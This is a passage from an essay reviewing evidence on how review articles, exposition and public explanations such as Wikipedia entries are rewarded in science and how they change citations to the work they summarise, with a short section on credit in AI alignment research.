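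The citation advantage of reviews also grows with age. Among papers published in 2000, reviews had 2.2 times as many citations as articles after one year and 3.13 times as many after 15 years. This is some evidence against the worry that explanations lose readers faster than results do, though most of the fields in this sample are settled.

Differences between fields are large:

| Field | Reviews as a share of all publications | Reviews as a share of the most cited 1% |
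|---|---|---|
| Pharmacology | 10.89% | 51.2% |
| Neurosciences | 6.10% | 32.7% |
| Multidisciplinary physics | 1.96% | 17.2% |
| Electrical engineering | 0.47% | 5.3% |
| Mathematics | 0.14% | 1.1% |

Reviews made up 1.5% of chemical engineering's output but 65% of its 1,000 most cited publications, according to *Bibliometric analysis of the world scientific production in Chemical Engineering during 2000-2011* (2020).

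The table understates how well reviews do in mathematics, which makes the field look like the exception. Reviews are about eight times as common among the most cited 1% of mathematics papers as among all mathematics papers. They are rare at the top mainly because mathematicians publish so few. Some of that rarity may also come from labelling. The database classifies a paper as a review largely by whether it uses that word or appears in a review journal or section, so it may miss papers that mathematicians call surveys or lectures. Until 2010 it also counted some original research as reviews, because it gave that label to any paper with more than 100 references.

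Averages also exaggerate what a typical author can expect, because a few papers receive a large share of all citations. Smyth and Cunningham therefore used medians. They divided the citations of almost 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024 by the average for each paper's field and year. The median research paper scored 0.44, and the median narrative review, a survey without a fixed search method, scored 0.66. Systematic reviews scored 0.90 and meta-analyses 0.88. So a typical narrative review gets about one and a half times as many citations as a typical research paper, and a typical systematic review about twice as many.

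This advantage is shrinking for the more formal kinds of review. Between 2000–2009 and 2015–2024, the median score of meta-analyses fell from 1.40 to 0.81 and that of systematic reviews from 1.04 to 0.86. The median score of narrative reviews rose from 0.60 to 0.69, slightly faster than that of research papers. Smyth and Cunningham suspect saturation. The yearly number of systematic reviews grew 40-fold from 2000 to 2024, while that of research papers grew 2.6-fold, and the decline began around when software for producing formal reviews appeared. This timing is consistent with saturation but doesn't prove that saturation caused the decline.

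The split matters for unsettled fields because they often have no comparable results to combine in a meta-analysis and have to rely mostly on narrative reviews. These reviews earn the smallest premium, but they have kept it. They do best at the very top, making up over 8% of the most cited 1% of papers but 2.3% of papers overall.

However, citations per paper do not show whether a review was a good use of its author's time. Smyth and Cunningham mention an estimate that twelve Cochrane reviews take twelve years of work by traditional methods. If such a review gets twice the citations of an ordinary paper, it gets more citations for the time spent only when the ordinary paper would have taken more than six months.

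Not every author can expect the same citation advantage from writing a review. Editors of narrative reviews deliberately recruit leading names, so part of the advantage may come from the authors rather than the genre. The top entry in a list of the 50 most cited reviews of 2013–2017 is *Deep learning*, by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to create the subject they were reviewing. *A Brief Review of SIAM Review* (2011), a study of an applied mathematics journal, suggests that unsolicited surveys are cited less than invited ones, though the recent surveys in its data had also had less time to collect citations.

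That study also allows a comparison between kinds of distillation, because the journal publishes several. Its surveys typically collected more citations than research papers, and an invited survey of networks by Mark Newman was by far the most cited article in any of the publisher's journals. The section for expository research papers did consistently worse than the surveys. Education papers attracted little interest, and although they were the shortest, referees took longer over them than over almost anything else in the journal. Synthesis seems to earn many more citations than exposition or teaching.

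### Review journals

Journals also gain from publishing reviews. The usual measure of a journal's standing is its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations a year to its recent articles. According to the American Physical Society (2025), *Reviews of Modern Physics* has the highest impact factor in multidisciplinary physics, above journals that publish new experiments and theories. In education research, the American Educational Research Association lists an impact factor of 8.6 in 2026 for its *Review of Educational Research*, compared with 3.8 for its *American Educational Research Journal*, which publishes original studies.

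Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero report that many journal editors see reviews as a way to raise their journal's impact factor. Researchers who can write a competent review should therefore find editors willing to publish it, at least in fields that have review journals. New fields often have none, so people who write distillations in them have to publish wherever they can.

### Hiring, promotion and grants

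Whether citations lead to jobs depends on how employers use them. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero describe Spanish rules that link the two unusually directly. In 2017 and 2018, the Complutense University of Madrid offered promotion to some researchers whose work over five years had been cited more than 1.5 times the world average for their field.

Reviews make that target easier to reach. A researcher whose articles each receive the average number of citations for an article, and whose reviews each receive 2.95 times as many, would pass a threshold of 1.5 times the article average once a little over a quarter of their papers were reviews (0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 2.95 ≈ 1.5). Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero fear that some researchers will write reviews instead of doing original research because it is one of the fastest ways to improve their citation record.

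Most promotion rules are less mechanical, but they still favour work that looks like a journal article. For *Academic criteria for promotion and tenure in biomedical sciences faculties* (2020), Danielle Rice and colleagues read the guidelines of 92 universities and found that 95% mentioned peer-reviewed publications, 67% grant funding and 28% journal impact factors. A review article counts as a peer-reviewed publication and often helps with impact factors, but lecture notes, a glossary or a clear explanation on a website do neither, however many people use them. Written guidelines also do not show how committee members weigh reviews against discoveries in private discussion.

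Funders reward distillers mostly for work they have already published. In two large Spanish programmes, assessors based 30% of an application's grade on the research team, and each member's short CV began with figures such as total citations and citations per year. Another Spanish scheme, for centres of excellence, required the scientific director and at least ten other researchers to be above the same threshold of 1.5 times the average. A well-cited review helps with all of these, and so helps its author win money for the next project, which the funder will probably expect to produce new results.

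National assessments use different criteria for what counts as research. For its 2021 assessment of university research, the United Kingdom defined research as "a process of investigation leading to new insights, effectively shared". The definition includes effective sharing but also requires new insights, so a synthesis qualifies if it reaches a new conclusion. The rules expressly excluded teaching materials that do not embody original research, a description that fits most textbooks and most explanations of other people's work.

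Medicine is the main exception. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, the British public funder of health research, runs a programme that specifically funds evidence synthesis. Doctors and health services use the syntheses because they need to know which treatments work. Few fields without settled methods have comparable users for such work.

### What colleagues think of explainers

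The best-known dismissal of exposition comes from the number theorist G. H. Hardy, who wrote at the beginning of *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that "exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds." He was explaining why he found it sad to be writing about mathematics. He was in his sixties and believed he could no longer create any.

Hardy had himself done the kind of work he insulted. His article introducing number theory won the Mathematical Association of America's Chauvenet Prize for expository writing in 1932, and in 1938 he and E. M. Wright published a textbook on the same subject that students still use. The American Mathematical Society also awards a Steele Prize for Mathematical Exposition. So mathematicians do admire good exposition, at least when an established mathematician writes it. But a prize that goes to one or two authors a year cannot support a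 career, and neither prize has the standing of the Fields Medal.

Citation counts miss some of what experts value in a paper. For about a decade, the American Mathematical Society's reviewing service chose especially important new articles for "featured reviews". Smolinsky, Sage and colleagues (2020), in *Citations versus expert opinions*, compared these articles with the most cited mathematics papers published from 1993 to 2004, and concluded that the two methods of identifying important work were largely independent.

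Authors of reviews sometimes say the same about their own work. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero cite a questionnaire in which Norwegian scientists said that citation counts overstated the value of their reviews. The scientists may have absorbed their colleagues' low opinion of reviews, or they may have been right. It is often easier to cite a review than to read the papers it covers, so some citations reflect convenience more than gratitude. The original authors can also lose citations when researchers cite the review instead.

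### The complaint of the theoretical computer scientists

The *Statement on Conceptual Contributions in Theory*, which Scott Aaronson posted on his blog on 7 March 2008, was a complaint by ten theoretical computer scientists about how their field awards esteem. The signatories, who included Richard Karp and Shafi Goldwasser, were among the most successful people in the field, so they were not complaining about their own rejections. They were mainly concerned with two conferences, STOC and FOCS. In computer science, unlike most sciences, the leading conferences are the most prestigious places to publish, so the committees that choose the papers have a lot of influence over careers.

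The statement's signatories criticized these committees for giving conceptual contributions little weight compared with technical ones and for regarding technical simplicity as a drawback. They used "conceptual contribution" to mean something that a researcher can explain briefly with little notation and that changes how others see a subject, such as a new way to model a known problem or a connection between two known problems. This definition covers much of the work of clarification and restatement, but not surveys or faithful explanations of another person's theory.

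The signatories also explained that the bias persists even among fair-minded reviewers because once people understand a good concept, it becomes part of how they think, and they forget they ever lacked it. They advised anyone who wanted to dismiss a paper as obvious to ask, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?"

Many of the more than 100 comments on Aaronson's post agreed. Maleq Khan described a paper with a simple method and good results that several conferences had rejected. Reviewers kept objecting to its simplicity, which only one saw as an asset. Khan believed that FOCS had earlier accepted a much weaker result with a more complicated proof. Michael Mitzenmacher said he had written papers whose concepts were more interesting than their mathematics, and generally did not send them to either conference. If many people did that, counting rejected papers would understate the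 bias.

Among the dissenters, one anonymous commenter pointed out that reviewers usually agree on whether a proof is difficult but would not agree on which concepts are important, and might all be wrong. A commenter named Kirk argued that theory committees should judge the proof because they are qualified to do that, whereas they have no expertise in whether a result will surprise economists or physicists. Gil Kalai thought rules of thumb were of little use and committees had to decide each case on its merits. He added that not every paper claiming an important conceptual advance makes one, that a high bar for such claims is healthy, and that good ideas can prevail without FOCS or STOC.

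Shortly before STOC met that May, the Computational Complexity (2008) blog argued that almost nobody opposed papers with important concepts, but that conferences could accept only a fraction of the strong papers they received, and strong technical papers were much easier to recognise. If this is correct, busy reviewers with too few places to give will favour whatever they can check, even if none of them shares Hardy's contempt. In a comment on Aaronson's post, a reader named Piotr noted that submissions had risen sharply over a decade while the number of accepted papers had stayed flat or fallen, and suggested accepting more.

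Some theorists responded by creating another place to publish. The Innovations in Computer Science conference, later renamed Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, first met in Beijing in 2010. In their calls for papers, the organizers ask for research with "a strong conceptual message". The conference still runs, so there was real demand for it. But it rewards authors for new concepts, models and connections, and a paper that only explained somebody else's theory would still be hard to publish there.

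All the evidence for this episode is testimony. Nobody showed that committees rejected conceptual papers more often than technical papers of equal value, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because people disagreed about how to judge that value. The testimony is still good evidence that experienced people in a field with very clear standards of proof found clarification harder to reward than technical work.

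### New results have trouble too

The most novel papers often don't do best, which suggests that evaluators don't simply prefer novelty to explanation. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined research articles published in 2001 across all scientific fields. They counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of less closely related journals. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%, but this took many years. In the short term they were less likely to be highly cited, and they tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected.

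This measure detects unusual combinations of sources, so an ambitious synthesis might also score highly on it, and the finding is therefore partly about distillation. A paper that connects two distant literatures for the first time may do well eventually, but a young researcher whose next job depends on three years of citations cannot wait that long.

Scientists who come second lose less credit than the priority rule implies. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races between teams of structural biologists to work out the shape of the same protein. They identified the teams that were beaten to publication using a public database that records when each team deposits its results. These teams were only 2.5% less likely to publish at all. They were 18% less likely to get into a top journal and received 20% fewer citations, so the loser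 of a race still got about 45% of the two teams' citations. The effects on careers were modest. Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein expected a considerably larger penalty.

So some repetition earns nearly full credit, provided it has the form of a normal research paper. This makes it harder to blame the priority rule alone for how little credit distillation gets. Structural biologists can tell at once that the second team did difficult, competent work, and the theorists' committees could tell the same from a long proof. Highly novel papers and clear explanations are harder to judge because reviewers have no standard method for checking their value.

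The survey result also suggests that beliefs about credit can themselves be harmful. Researchers who overestimate how much being second hurts their careers may also overestimate the harm from spending six months on a review. If so, a field could get more distillation just by publishing accurate figures on its effect on careers, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Credit in AI alignment

In AI alignment, the figures on review articles apply only partly. Researchers publish much of their work as forum posts, which databases of journal articles do not count, so a popular explanation may add nothing to its author's citation record. Credit for explanation therefore depends more on grantmakers and employers.

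In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research. Most of them called for experiments on language models, such as tests of whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. One area, conceptual clarity about the risks from powerful AI, gave clarification some place as a type of research, but none covered surveys, textbooks or explanations of existing work. Theoretical computer science has treated clarification and exposition in the same way. The 2026 agenda *AI Security Priorities* likewise included a standard taxonomy. Apart from a few prizes and contests, people who mainly explain existing work have had to find support as teachers, writers or organisers.

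Across all these fields, the complaint that distillation earns less credit than new results is mostly right about exposition, which does poorly on every form of credit considered here except a few prizes. It is wrong about citations of review articles and any decision based on those citations. Clarification is in between. People who clarify an idea can earn a lot of credit if colleagues come to regard the idea as theirs, as biologists did with Mayr, but reviewers often cannot reliably recognise a clarification when it is new. This problem is probably worst in unsettled fields, because they need a lot of clarification and their reviewers have the fewest shared standards for judging it.

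## What review articles do to the research they cover

Review articles attract more citations than ordinary papers, and some of those citations may come at the expense of the papers being summarised. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) tested this on several million articles and also asked whether a review changes how later researchers connect the papers in a field.

A review article might affect the papers it cites in one of three ways. It could bring them more readers. It could become what sociologists call a black box, where other researchers cite the review for its findings and stop citing the papers themselves. Or it could reduce the field to a few papers and the connections between them, so that those few gain attention while most lose it.

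### The data and the model

McMahan and McFarland used records of about 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. They counted as reviews only the 6,495 articles in journals from Annual Reviews, a publisher whose editors invite recognised experts to survey their fields. This definition misses most reviews, but the database's own labels are unreliable, and counting some reviews as ordinary articles should make any effect look smaller than it is. About 9% of the articles were cited in at least one Annual Reviews article.

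Their statistical model predicts how many citations a paper receives each year, excluding citations from the reviews themselves. A typical paper's citations peak around the fifth year and then decline, but this pattern varies a lot between papers, so the model fits a separate curve to each one. It also adjusts for the journal's impact factor, the subject, and the paper's length and references. They then check whether a paper's citations depart from its curve after a review cites it.

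Papers that reviewers choose may differ from other papers in ways that affect their later citations. To control for this, McMahan and McFarland estimated how "reviewable" each paper was by counting how often other authors cited it alongside papers covered by a review that left it out. This is roughly the number of times a reviewer could have included the paper but didn't. The results were similar without this control.

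### Most reviewed papers lose citations

The study's two main figures seem to conflict. The model's average coefficient for reviews is −0.119, which means a paper gets about 11% fewer citations in each year after a review first cites it (e^−0.119 ≈ 0.89). But among the papers that reviews cited, the median predicted loss is 38%.

The figures describe different groups. The 11% is an average over all papers in the model, including the large majority that no Annual Reviews article ever cited. Those papers provide no information about a review's effect, and McMahan and McFarland acknowledge that including them may pull the average towards zero. In a simpler version of the model, where the effect could vary only between journals, the average coefficient was about −0.40, a loss of 33%, which is close to the average among reviewed papers in the main model. So for a paper that an Annual Reviews article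 cites, a loss of a third or slightly more is the better estimate. A paper that would otherwise have collected 100 more citations would collect about 62 to 67.

McMahan and McFarland also state that a third review brings the loss to about 30%, on the same scale as the 11%. That figure doesn't quite fit their description of the model. They measured reviews as log₂(1 + number of reviews), so one review counts as one unit and three reviews count as two. Two units give a loss of 21% (e^−0.238 ≈ 0.79), while three units would give 30%.

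The effect varies widely between papers. The model predicts that about 30% of reviewed papers gain citations, and that about 12% of those (three or four in every hundred reviewed papers) more than double them. Predicted losses are smaller in medical and social science journals and in journals with high impact factors. These figures depend on the model, since nobody can observe how many citations a reviewed paper would have received without the review.

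An earlier study found no loss. *The kiss of death?* (Lachance, Poirier and Larivière, 2014) followed biomedical papers from 1990 that a review first cited in 1992 or 1995. It found no significant change after the review in how each paper's lifetime citations were spread over the years. Papers in clinical research showed no sign of an effect either. Both studies may be right, because Lachance and colleagues did not look only at Annual Reviews. An invited survey by a leading expert could replace the papers it covers as the standard citation, while an ordinary review might have little effect on their citations.

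### How the map of a field changes

To study structure, McMahan and McFarland drew a network of the papers in each review's reference list. Two papers are linked if a third paper cites both, and the link is stronger if more papers do so. They drew each network twice, for the seven years before the review and the seven years after, and measured two things.

Path length measures the distance between papers, which is the length of the shortest route along the links. The length of a link is one divided by the number of papers that cite both of the papers it joins, so papers that researchers often cite together are close. Clustering measures how often two papers linked to the same third paper are also linked to each other, which shows how much the network consists of tight groups.

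An invented example shows how citation patterns can change. Papers A, B and C belong to one cluster, D, E and F belong to another, and X is a little-cited paper relevant to both. The table gives the number of later papers that cite both papers in each pair.

| Pair | Seven years before the review | Seven years after |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and D–E | 10 each | 2 each |
| A–C, B–C, D–F and E–F | 10 each | 0 |
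| X–A and X–D | 2 each | 10 each |
| X–B, X–C, X–E and X–F | 0 | 10 each |

Before the review, the shortest route from B to E runs through A, X and D, with a length of 1/10 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/10 = 1.2. Afterwards it runs through X alone, with a length of 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2. Clustering also falls. Before the review, two papers share a linked neighbour in 11 cases, and in 6 of these (55%) they are also linked to each other. Afterwards they are linked in 6 of 19 cases (32%). A newcomer who saw only the later network would take X for the central paper and might not realise there had been two groups.

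Networks with more links have shorter paths anyway, so McMahan and McFarland's actual measures compare each network with random networks of the same size whose papers have the same total link strength.

McMahan and McFarland also had to consider that young fields may consolidate without reviews. Before the reviews appeared, the papers they covered tended to form tight clusters with only occasional links between them, and had come out within a fairly narrow span of years, as one would expect of a new specialty. To account for this, McMahan and McFarland matched each of the roughly 6,500 reviews with an article from elsewhere that had a similar reference list. The matching criteria included the number of references, the shape of the network, the age of the papers and the citations those papers already had.

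After the reviews were published, path length fell by 0.11 standard deviations more for the reviewed papers than for the matched ones, and clustering fell by 0.07 more. These effects are small; 0.11 standard deviations in the height of adult men is less than a centimetre. In a comparison without matching, the difference in clustering was three times as large, so much of the merging would probably have happened anyway.

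However, many of the matched articles were also reviews or broad syntheses, such as a systematic review of childhood predictors of adult obesity. The comparison therefore mainly measures how much more effect an Annual Reviews article has than an ordinary synthesis, and probably understates the effect of reviewing.

Most of the papers that became more central had already been fairly central and had connected papers with no other links to each other, as X does in the example. Reviewers cited their own work more than other authors did, but this did not seem to matter much, since their own papers gained no more centrality than self-cited papers in the matched lists.

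One of McMahan and McFarland's examples is a 1997 review of integrated assessment models, which combine climate science with economics and policy. Before the review, the research formed separate clusters on regional policy, uncertainty and climate modelling. Seven years later, it formed one dense network around a few hubs. Matt Clancy, in *literature reviews and innovation*, notes that the main hub was a paper that had few citations before the review but was already linked to two of the clusters. McMahan and McFarland chose this case because it fits their account, so it illustrates the change but is little evidence of how common it is.

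One study of review articles concludes that a field's founding papers tend to be forgotten in favour of papers that connected existing ideas. If so, some connecting work is rewarded, but its author has to wait for an expert to feature it in a review.

### Whether the reviews caused the change

Clancy thinks the reviews are at least partly responsible but says this is very difficult to prove. Annual Reviews might simply record changes already under way. Two reference lists can look statistically alike even when people in the field would see at once that one subject was about to take off. He suggests that in the ideal experiment, Annual Reviews would commission a batch of reviews and publish a random selection of them.

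As a check, McMahan and McFarland redrew the networks without any article that cited the review, and the results hardly changed. They take this as a sign that reviews shape a field well beyond their direct influence, which is possible, since researchers pick up citations from one another. But the same result would appear if the field was changing for some other reason and the review had no effect. A review that redirected attention should presumably have the most effect on the people who cite it.

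In the matched lists, bridging papers, which connect otherwise separate work, tended to become more central even without a review. The extra gain after a review was only about a quarter as large as this general tendency. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports something similar at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It identified 3,228 papers that bridged topics. Yearly citations from other topics into these papers' own topics then rose from an average of 242 to 849, with no review involved. But the analysis had no comparison group for bridging papers, and the conference was growing very fast, so much of that increase would have happened anyway.

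The evidence from the drop in citations has a similar weakness. Experts may choose papers to review when interest in them peaks, in which case citations would fall even without a review. Separate curves for each paper and the control for reviewability reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

### Lost credit and saved reading

Suppose reviews do reduce citations to the papers they cover. Whether this is bad depends on what the citing authors would have done otherwise. Some would have read and cited five papers but now read and cite one review, which saves them time, but each of the five loses a citation. Some take an idea from one of the original papers but credit the reviewer. Others work in distant fields and would never have found the original papers, so those papers lose no citations when these authors cite the review.

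McMahan and McFarland did not trace where individual citations went, and their figures cannot separate the first two groups. In *Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals*, Teixeira, Thomaz and colleagues (2013) looked at what authors were citing reviews for. They judged that 15% of the citations wrongly credited review authors with other scientists' ideas and another 22% were inaccurate. Misplaced credit is therefore common enough to matter in ecology, but most citations of reviews seem legitimate.

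There is also evidence about readers from distant fields. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, call a citation "generalized" if the citing paper cites none of the cited work's references and none of the other papers that cite it. This happens when an author borrows a self-contained piece of knowledge without engaging with the literature around it. Papers that received many generalized citations were especially likely to be reviews, and were also cited across a wider range of topics. Citing papers mentioned a work 1.3 times on average when the citation was generalized, compared with 1.8 times when they also cited much of its reference list. So reviews seem to reach many readers outside their field, who use them lightly.

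Bibliometricians have tried to measure replacement more directly with disruption indices, which mostly give a paper a high score if later authors cite it without citing its references. A review that replaced its sources should therefore score highly. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) notes that a landmark review can become a field's standard citation and eclipse the earlier papers. It scored 1.17 million reviews with two indices. The usual index rated them far more disruptive than the baseline, but the paper's new index rated most of them as developing existing work.

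*Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) compared eight indices on 10.7 million papers. Original research had higher average scores on six of them, and reviews had higher scores on two. The indices disagree too much to show how often a review replaces its sources. The majority result can't resolve this disagreement, because the comparison was based on the assumption that reviews consolidate research and should score low.

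Citations also don't show what readers learn. Clancy describes an experiment by Nellis and colleagues in which 55 policymakers and others working on governance heard about trials of programmes that inform voters about politicians' performance. None of the trials had found a detectable effect on voting. People who heard a combined analysis of the trials gave these programmes 10–20% less of an imaginary budget than people who heard about a single trial. The sample was small and other results were less clear, but synthesis seems to have changed some minds.

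A review can also be cited often but have little visible effect on new research. *The impact of Cochrane Systematic Reviews* examined 60 reviews, 27 of which had at least 100 citations in Google Scholar. Only 13 of the 60 appeared in the plan or background section of a later primary study, and most of the known examples of follow-up research came from the reviewers themselves.

### Reviews of a field that disagrees

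Reviews simplify a field, which helps newcomers, who cannot read everything, decide where to start. McMahan and McFarland argue that this also helps a young specialty win acceptance, because outsiders will not take an area seriously until someone has given it a coherent outline. But in their view, reviews also suppress many of the field's internal debates.

The network data support this only in part. Researchers often cite two papers together because the papers contradict each other, so a link is not evidence that they agree. When links inside a cluster fade, later authors have stopped discussing its papers side by side, and disputes among specialists may be forgotten. Growing links between clusters mean that later authors are at least citing rival groups together, which could make their differences easier to see.

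*A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) gives more direct evidence that reviews can hide a disagreement. It examined reviews from 1969 to 1984 that discussed whether heart attack survivors should change the fats in their diet. Four randomised trials had tested this. The investigator in the Oslo trial thought his results supported the diet, while the investigators in the other three thought theirs did not. Later analyses that combined the four trials found no significant difference in heart attacks or deaths.

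Of the 62 reviews, 28 concluded that the trials supported the diet, and 23 of those cited only the Oslo trial, omitting the other three. Only nine of the 62 cited all four. The share of reviews that described the evidence as conflicting fell from 12 of 28 in the first seven years to 5 of 34 in the next eight. In December 1984 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health endorsed dietary treatment, and the controversy subsided for a time. Leng does not show that the reviews swayed the panel. He classified the reviews' conclusions himself from their wording, but the count of which trials they cited does not depend on his judgment.

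None of these reviews described a systematic search for evidence. A fixed search would have made it much harder to leave out three of four trials. In a field without settled methods, reviewers usually cannot rely fully on such a search, because they disagree about which studies bear on the question. They have to use their own judgment to select papers, and McMahan (2021), in *Does Research Being in a Review Article Cannibalize Your Citations?*, points out that another reviewer would not always choose the same central papers. He adds that these choices could reinforce existing barriers in science, such as those based on gender or race.

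In AI alignment, a review could hide disagreement about the field's goals. Jha and colleagues' three ideals (reliable service to users, good effects on society and the avoidance of takeover) could each have their own cluster of papers. A paper on reducing false statements by language models might connect all three and look central because it left out the main disagreement in the field. If an influential review made it the standard reference for alignment, newcomers could conclude that the three groups of researchers wanted the same thing, although they may disagree about whether such work is progress.

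In *Advancing Theory with Review Articles*, Post and colleagues (2019) advise people writing reviews of management research to look for contradictions and unwarranted assumptions, and to map areas of disagreement as well as agreement. In an unsettled field, following that advice probably matters more than covering every paper. A review that lists 300 papers but hides the central dispute will mislead a newcomer more than one that explains the dispute using 20.

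A field can also support several reviews from different schools. Each of Leng's reviews was one-sided, but they reached opposite conclusions, so a reader who compared several would have discovered the controversy. This is a reason to reward a second or third review of a contested subject.

It is uncertain how far McMahan and McFarland's results apply to such fields. Their reviewers were invited experts, and most of the papers came from widely read journals. Annual Reviews also tends to choose subjects that already have a sizeable literature. Much of the work on alignment appears on forums, which their database does not cover. McMahan and McFarland attribute the effect to the authority of the journals or their authors, so an equally good survey by an unknown writer might have little effect. Their data also end in 2016, and the formal kinds of review have since lost part of their citation advantage,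 which Smyth and Cunningham attribute to overproduction. When several reviews cover the same subject, each may now have less influence on which papers researchers continue to cite.

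## What public explanation does to research and to the people who write it

Experts write Annual Reviews articles for other researchers. Encyclopedia entries, newspaper reports and public talks are for a much wider audience, but that audience includes researchers. In 1865 Charles Darwin told T. H. Huxley that he sometimes thought popular treatises were almost as important to scientific progress as original work. His view is hard to test because a breakthrough leads to both more explanations and more research, so the two will rise together even if no researcher reads the explanations.

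### The Wikipedia experiment

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, avoided this problem by choosing at random which explanations the public could read. They took topics from textbooks and course syllabuses at leading universities, and PhD students checked which ones Wikipedia lacked. In chemistry, Wikipedia covered 93% of upper-level undergraduate topics but only 47% of master's-level ones, so they used graduate topics. The students wrote 43 chemistry articles of about 240 words, for $100 each. In January 2015 Thompson and Hanley uploaded a random half and kept the rest as controls.

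Citations would have been a poor measure of the effect. Universities tell researchers not to cite Wikipedia, and only about 0.01% of scientific papers do so. Thompson and Hanley therefore compared the wording of the articles with the wording of papers in 50 chemistry journals, using a measure called cosine similarity. It treats each text as a list of word counts, *v*, and divides the product of two lists by their lengths:

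similarity = (*v*₁ · *v*₂) / (|*v*₁| |*v*₂|)

If one text uses three words 3, 4 and 0 times, and another uses them 3, 0 and 4 times, their similarity is 9/(5 × 5) = 0.36. Texts with no words in common score 0, and texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1. Thompson and Hanley gave rare words more weight, so sharing "hydrastine" counts for more than sharing "were".

They compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers published three to nine months after it. Similarity to the control articles fell by 0.0255 percentage points, because chemists gradually move on to other topics. Similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.0075 points. The difference of 0.033 points is the estimated effect of uploading an article, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.013 to 0.053. Average similarity started at 1.48%, so the effect is a relative increase of about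 2%.

Most of the change occurred in papers on closely related topics. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each uploaded article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. They found 41 additional similar papers from Elsevier and scaled up from its 16% market share, which assumes that other publishers' papers responded in the same way.

### Why econometrics came out differently

Thompson and Hanley repeated the experiment with econometrics, the branch of economics that develops statistical methods.

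| | Chemistry | Econometrics |
|---|---|---|
| Articles written | 43 | 45 |
| Date of upload | January 2015 | November 2015 |
| Monthly views per uploaded article | about 4,400 | about 100 |
| Similarity before upload | 1.48% | 2.67% |
| Effect, in percentage points | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| Standard error | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Effect relative to starting similarity | 2.2% | 0.8% |

They attribute the weaker result to the small readership and leave it out of their main analysis. Economics journals also take much longer to publish than chemistry journals, so economists had probably finished most of the papers published in the nine-month window before the articles went online.

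The econometrics effect is still surprisingly large, given that the articles had less than 3% as many views as the chemistry articles. It is statistically significant and, in relative terms, more than a third the size of the chemistry effect. Perhaps a few readers have a lot of influence in a small field. But the standard errors could also be too small, which would weaken the chemistry result too. Standard errors can be too small when an experiment has only about 45 articles, however many papers it compares them with.

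The estimates also changed between versions of the paper, which was still a working paper when Thompson and Hanley last revised it in 2019. In an earlier version, they used a different vocabulary and found a relative effect of about 1% in chemistry and no significant average effect in econometrics. They first estimated that Wikipedia was about 2,000 times as cost-effective as traditional ways of spreading knowledge, then lowered the estimate to 120 times. *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017), a news release, reported a stronger effect in developing countries. Both versions of the paper found the reverse, with the largest effect among authors in the richest countries and no detectable effect in the poorest. The chemistry result stayed in the same direction and remained significant throughout, but its size is uncertain.

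### What the chemists changed

Similar wording does not show that chemists did different research. The effect was largest in introductions, where authors describe how their work fits into the field, and less than half as large in methods sections. Thompson and Hanley suggest that chemists used the articles much as they use reviews. However, most chemists whose papers appeared within nine months had probably planned their experiments before the upload, so the study could not have detected much influence on methods.

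Each article listed two or three academic references, so the experiment also randomised which references appeared on Wikipedia. In the latest version, references in the uploaded articles received 91% more citations than those in the control articles. This result is less secure than the one about wording. In another model in the same version, the advantage is about 24% and not statistically significant. None of these models adjusts for how often researchers had cited the references beforehand. When a model in the earlier version did, the link between page views and citations almost disappeared. In a further model, references that were already well cited appeared to gain more from page views.

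Thompson and Hanley also checked whether the papers most similar to the uploaded articles were cited more or less than those most similar to the controls. They found no difference, so there is no sign that using Wikipedia made chemists' papers better or worse.

### Newspapers and tweets

Better-known evidence about publicity predates the web. In 1991, the sociologist David Phillips and three colleagues compared each *New England Journal of Medicine* paper that the *New York Times* had covered in 1979 with papers of the same type from the same issue that the newspaper had not covered. Phillips's university reported that the covered papers received 73% more citations in the first year, and significantly more in each of the ten years after publication (UCSD, 1991).

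Journalists might have picked papers that researchers would have cited anyway. A strike at the *Times* from August to November 1978 let Phillips check this. During the strike, the newspaper still prepared a reduced edition for the record, with journalists selecting medical papers to report, but did not sell it to the public.

Papers that journalists select might be cited more often even without publicity. In a normal year, the citation gap between covered and uncovered papers includes both that advantage and the effect of publicity. During the strike, the selected papers got no publicity, so the gap includes only the first. Subtracting the strike gap from the normal gap therefore gives the effect of publicity. Phillips found that the papers selected during the strike had no comparable advantage, and concluded that most of the usual gap came from publicity.

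The comparison is informative because the strike removed the readers but not the journalists' judgment. But the strike lasted only about three months, so the test relied on few papers and could have missed a moderate value of *S*. Journalists may also have chosen less carefully when they knew the public would not see their work. The 73% figure comes from the 1979 comparison alone and is not a precise estimate of *P*.

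A recent randomised experiment found a much smaller effect. Scientists with large followings on Twitter, now X, picked five papers at random from a journal, tweeted about one and left the other four as controls. They did this ten times for each of 11 journals, and people downloaded the tweeted papers 2.6 to 3.9 times as often as the others, according to Scimex's *Tweeting about your science paper might not give it the citation rate*. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024) reports that after three years the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. A small benefit is still possible, but one near 73% looks unlikely.

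The two results can both be right. The *Times* covered papers that its journalists thought important, whereas the scientists tweeted about papers chosen at random. Publicity may help only those papers that contain something many researchers can use. A report in the *Times* was also rarer in 1979 than a tweet is now, and other news media tended to follow the newspaper's choices.

### The Sagan effect

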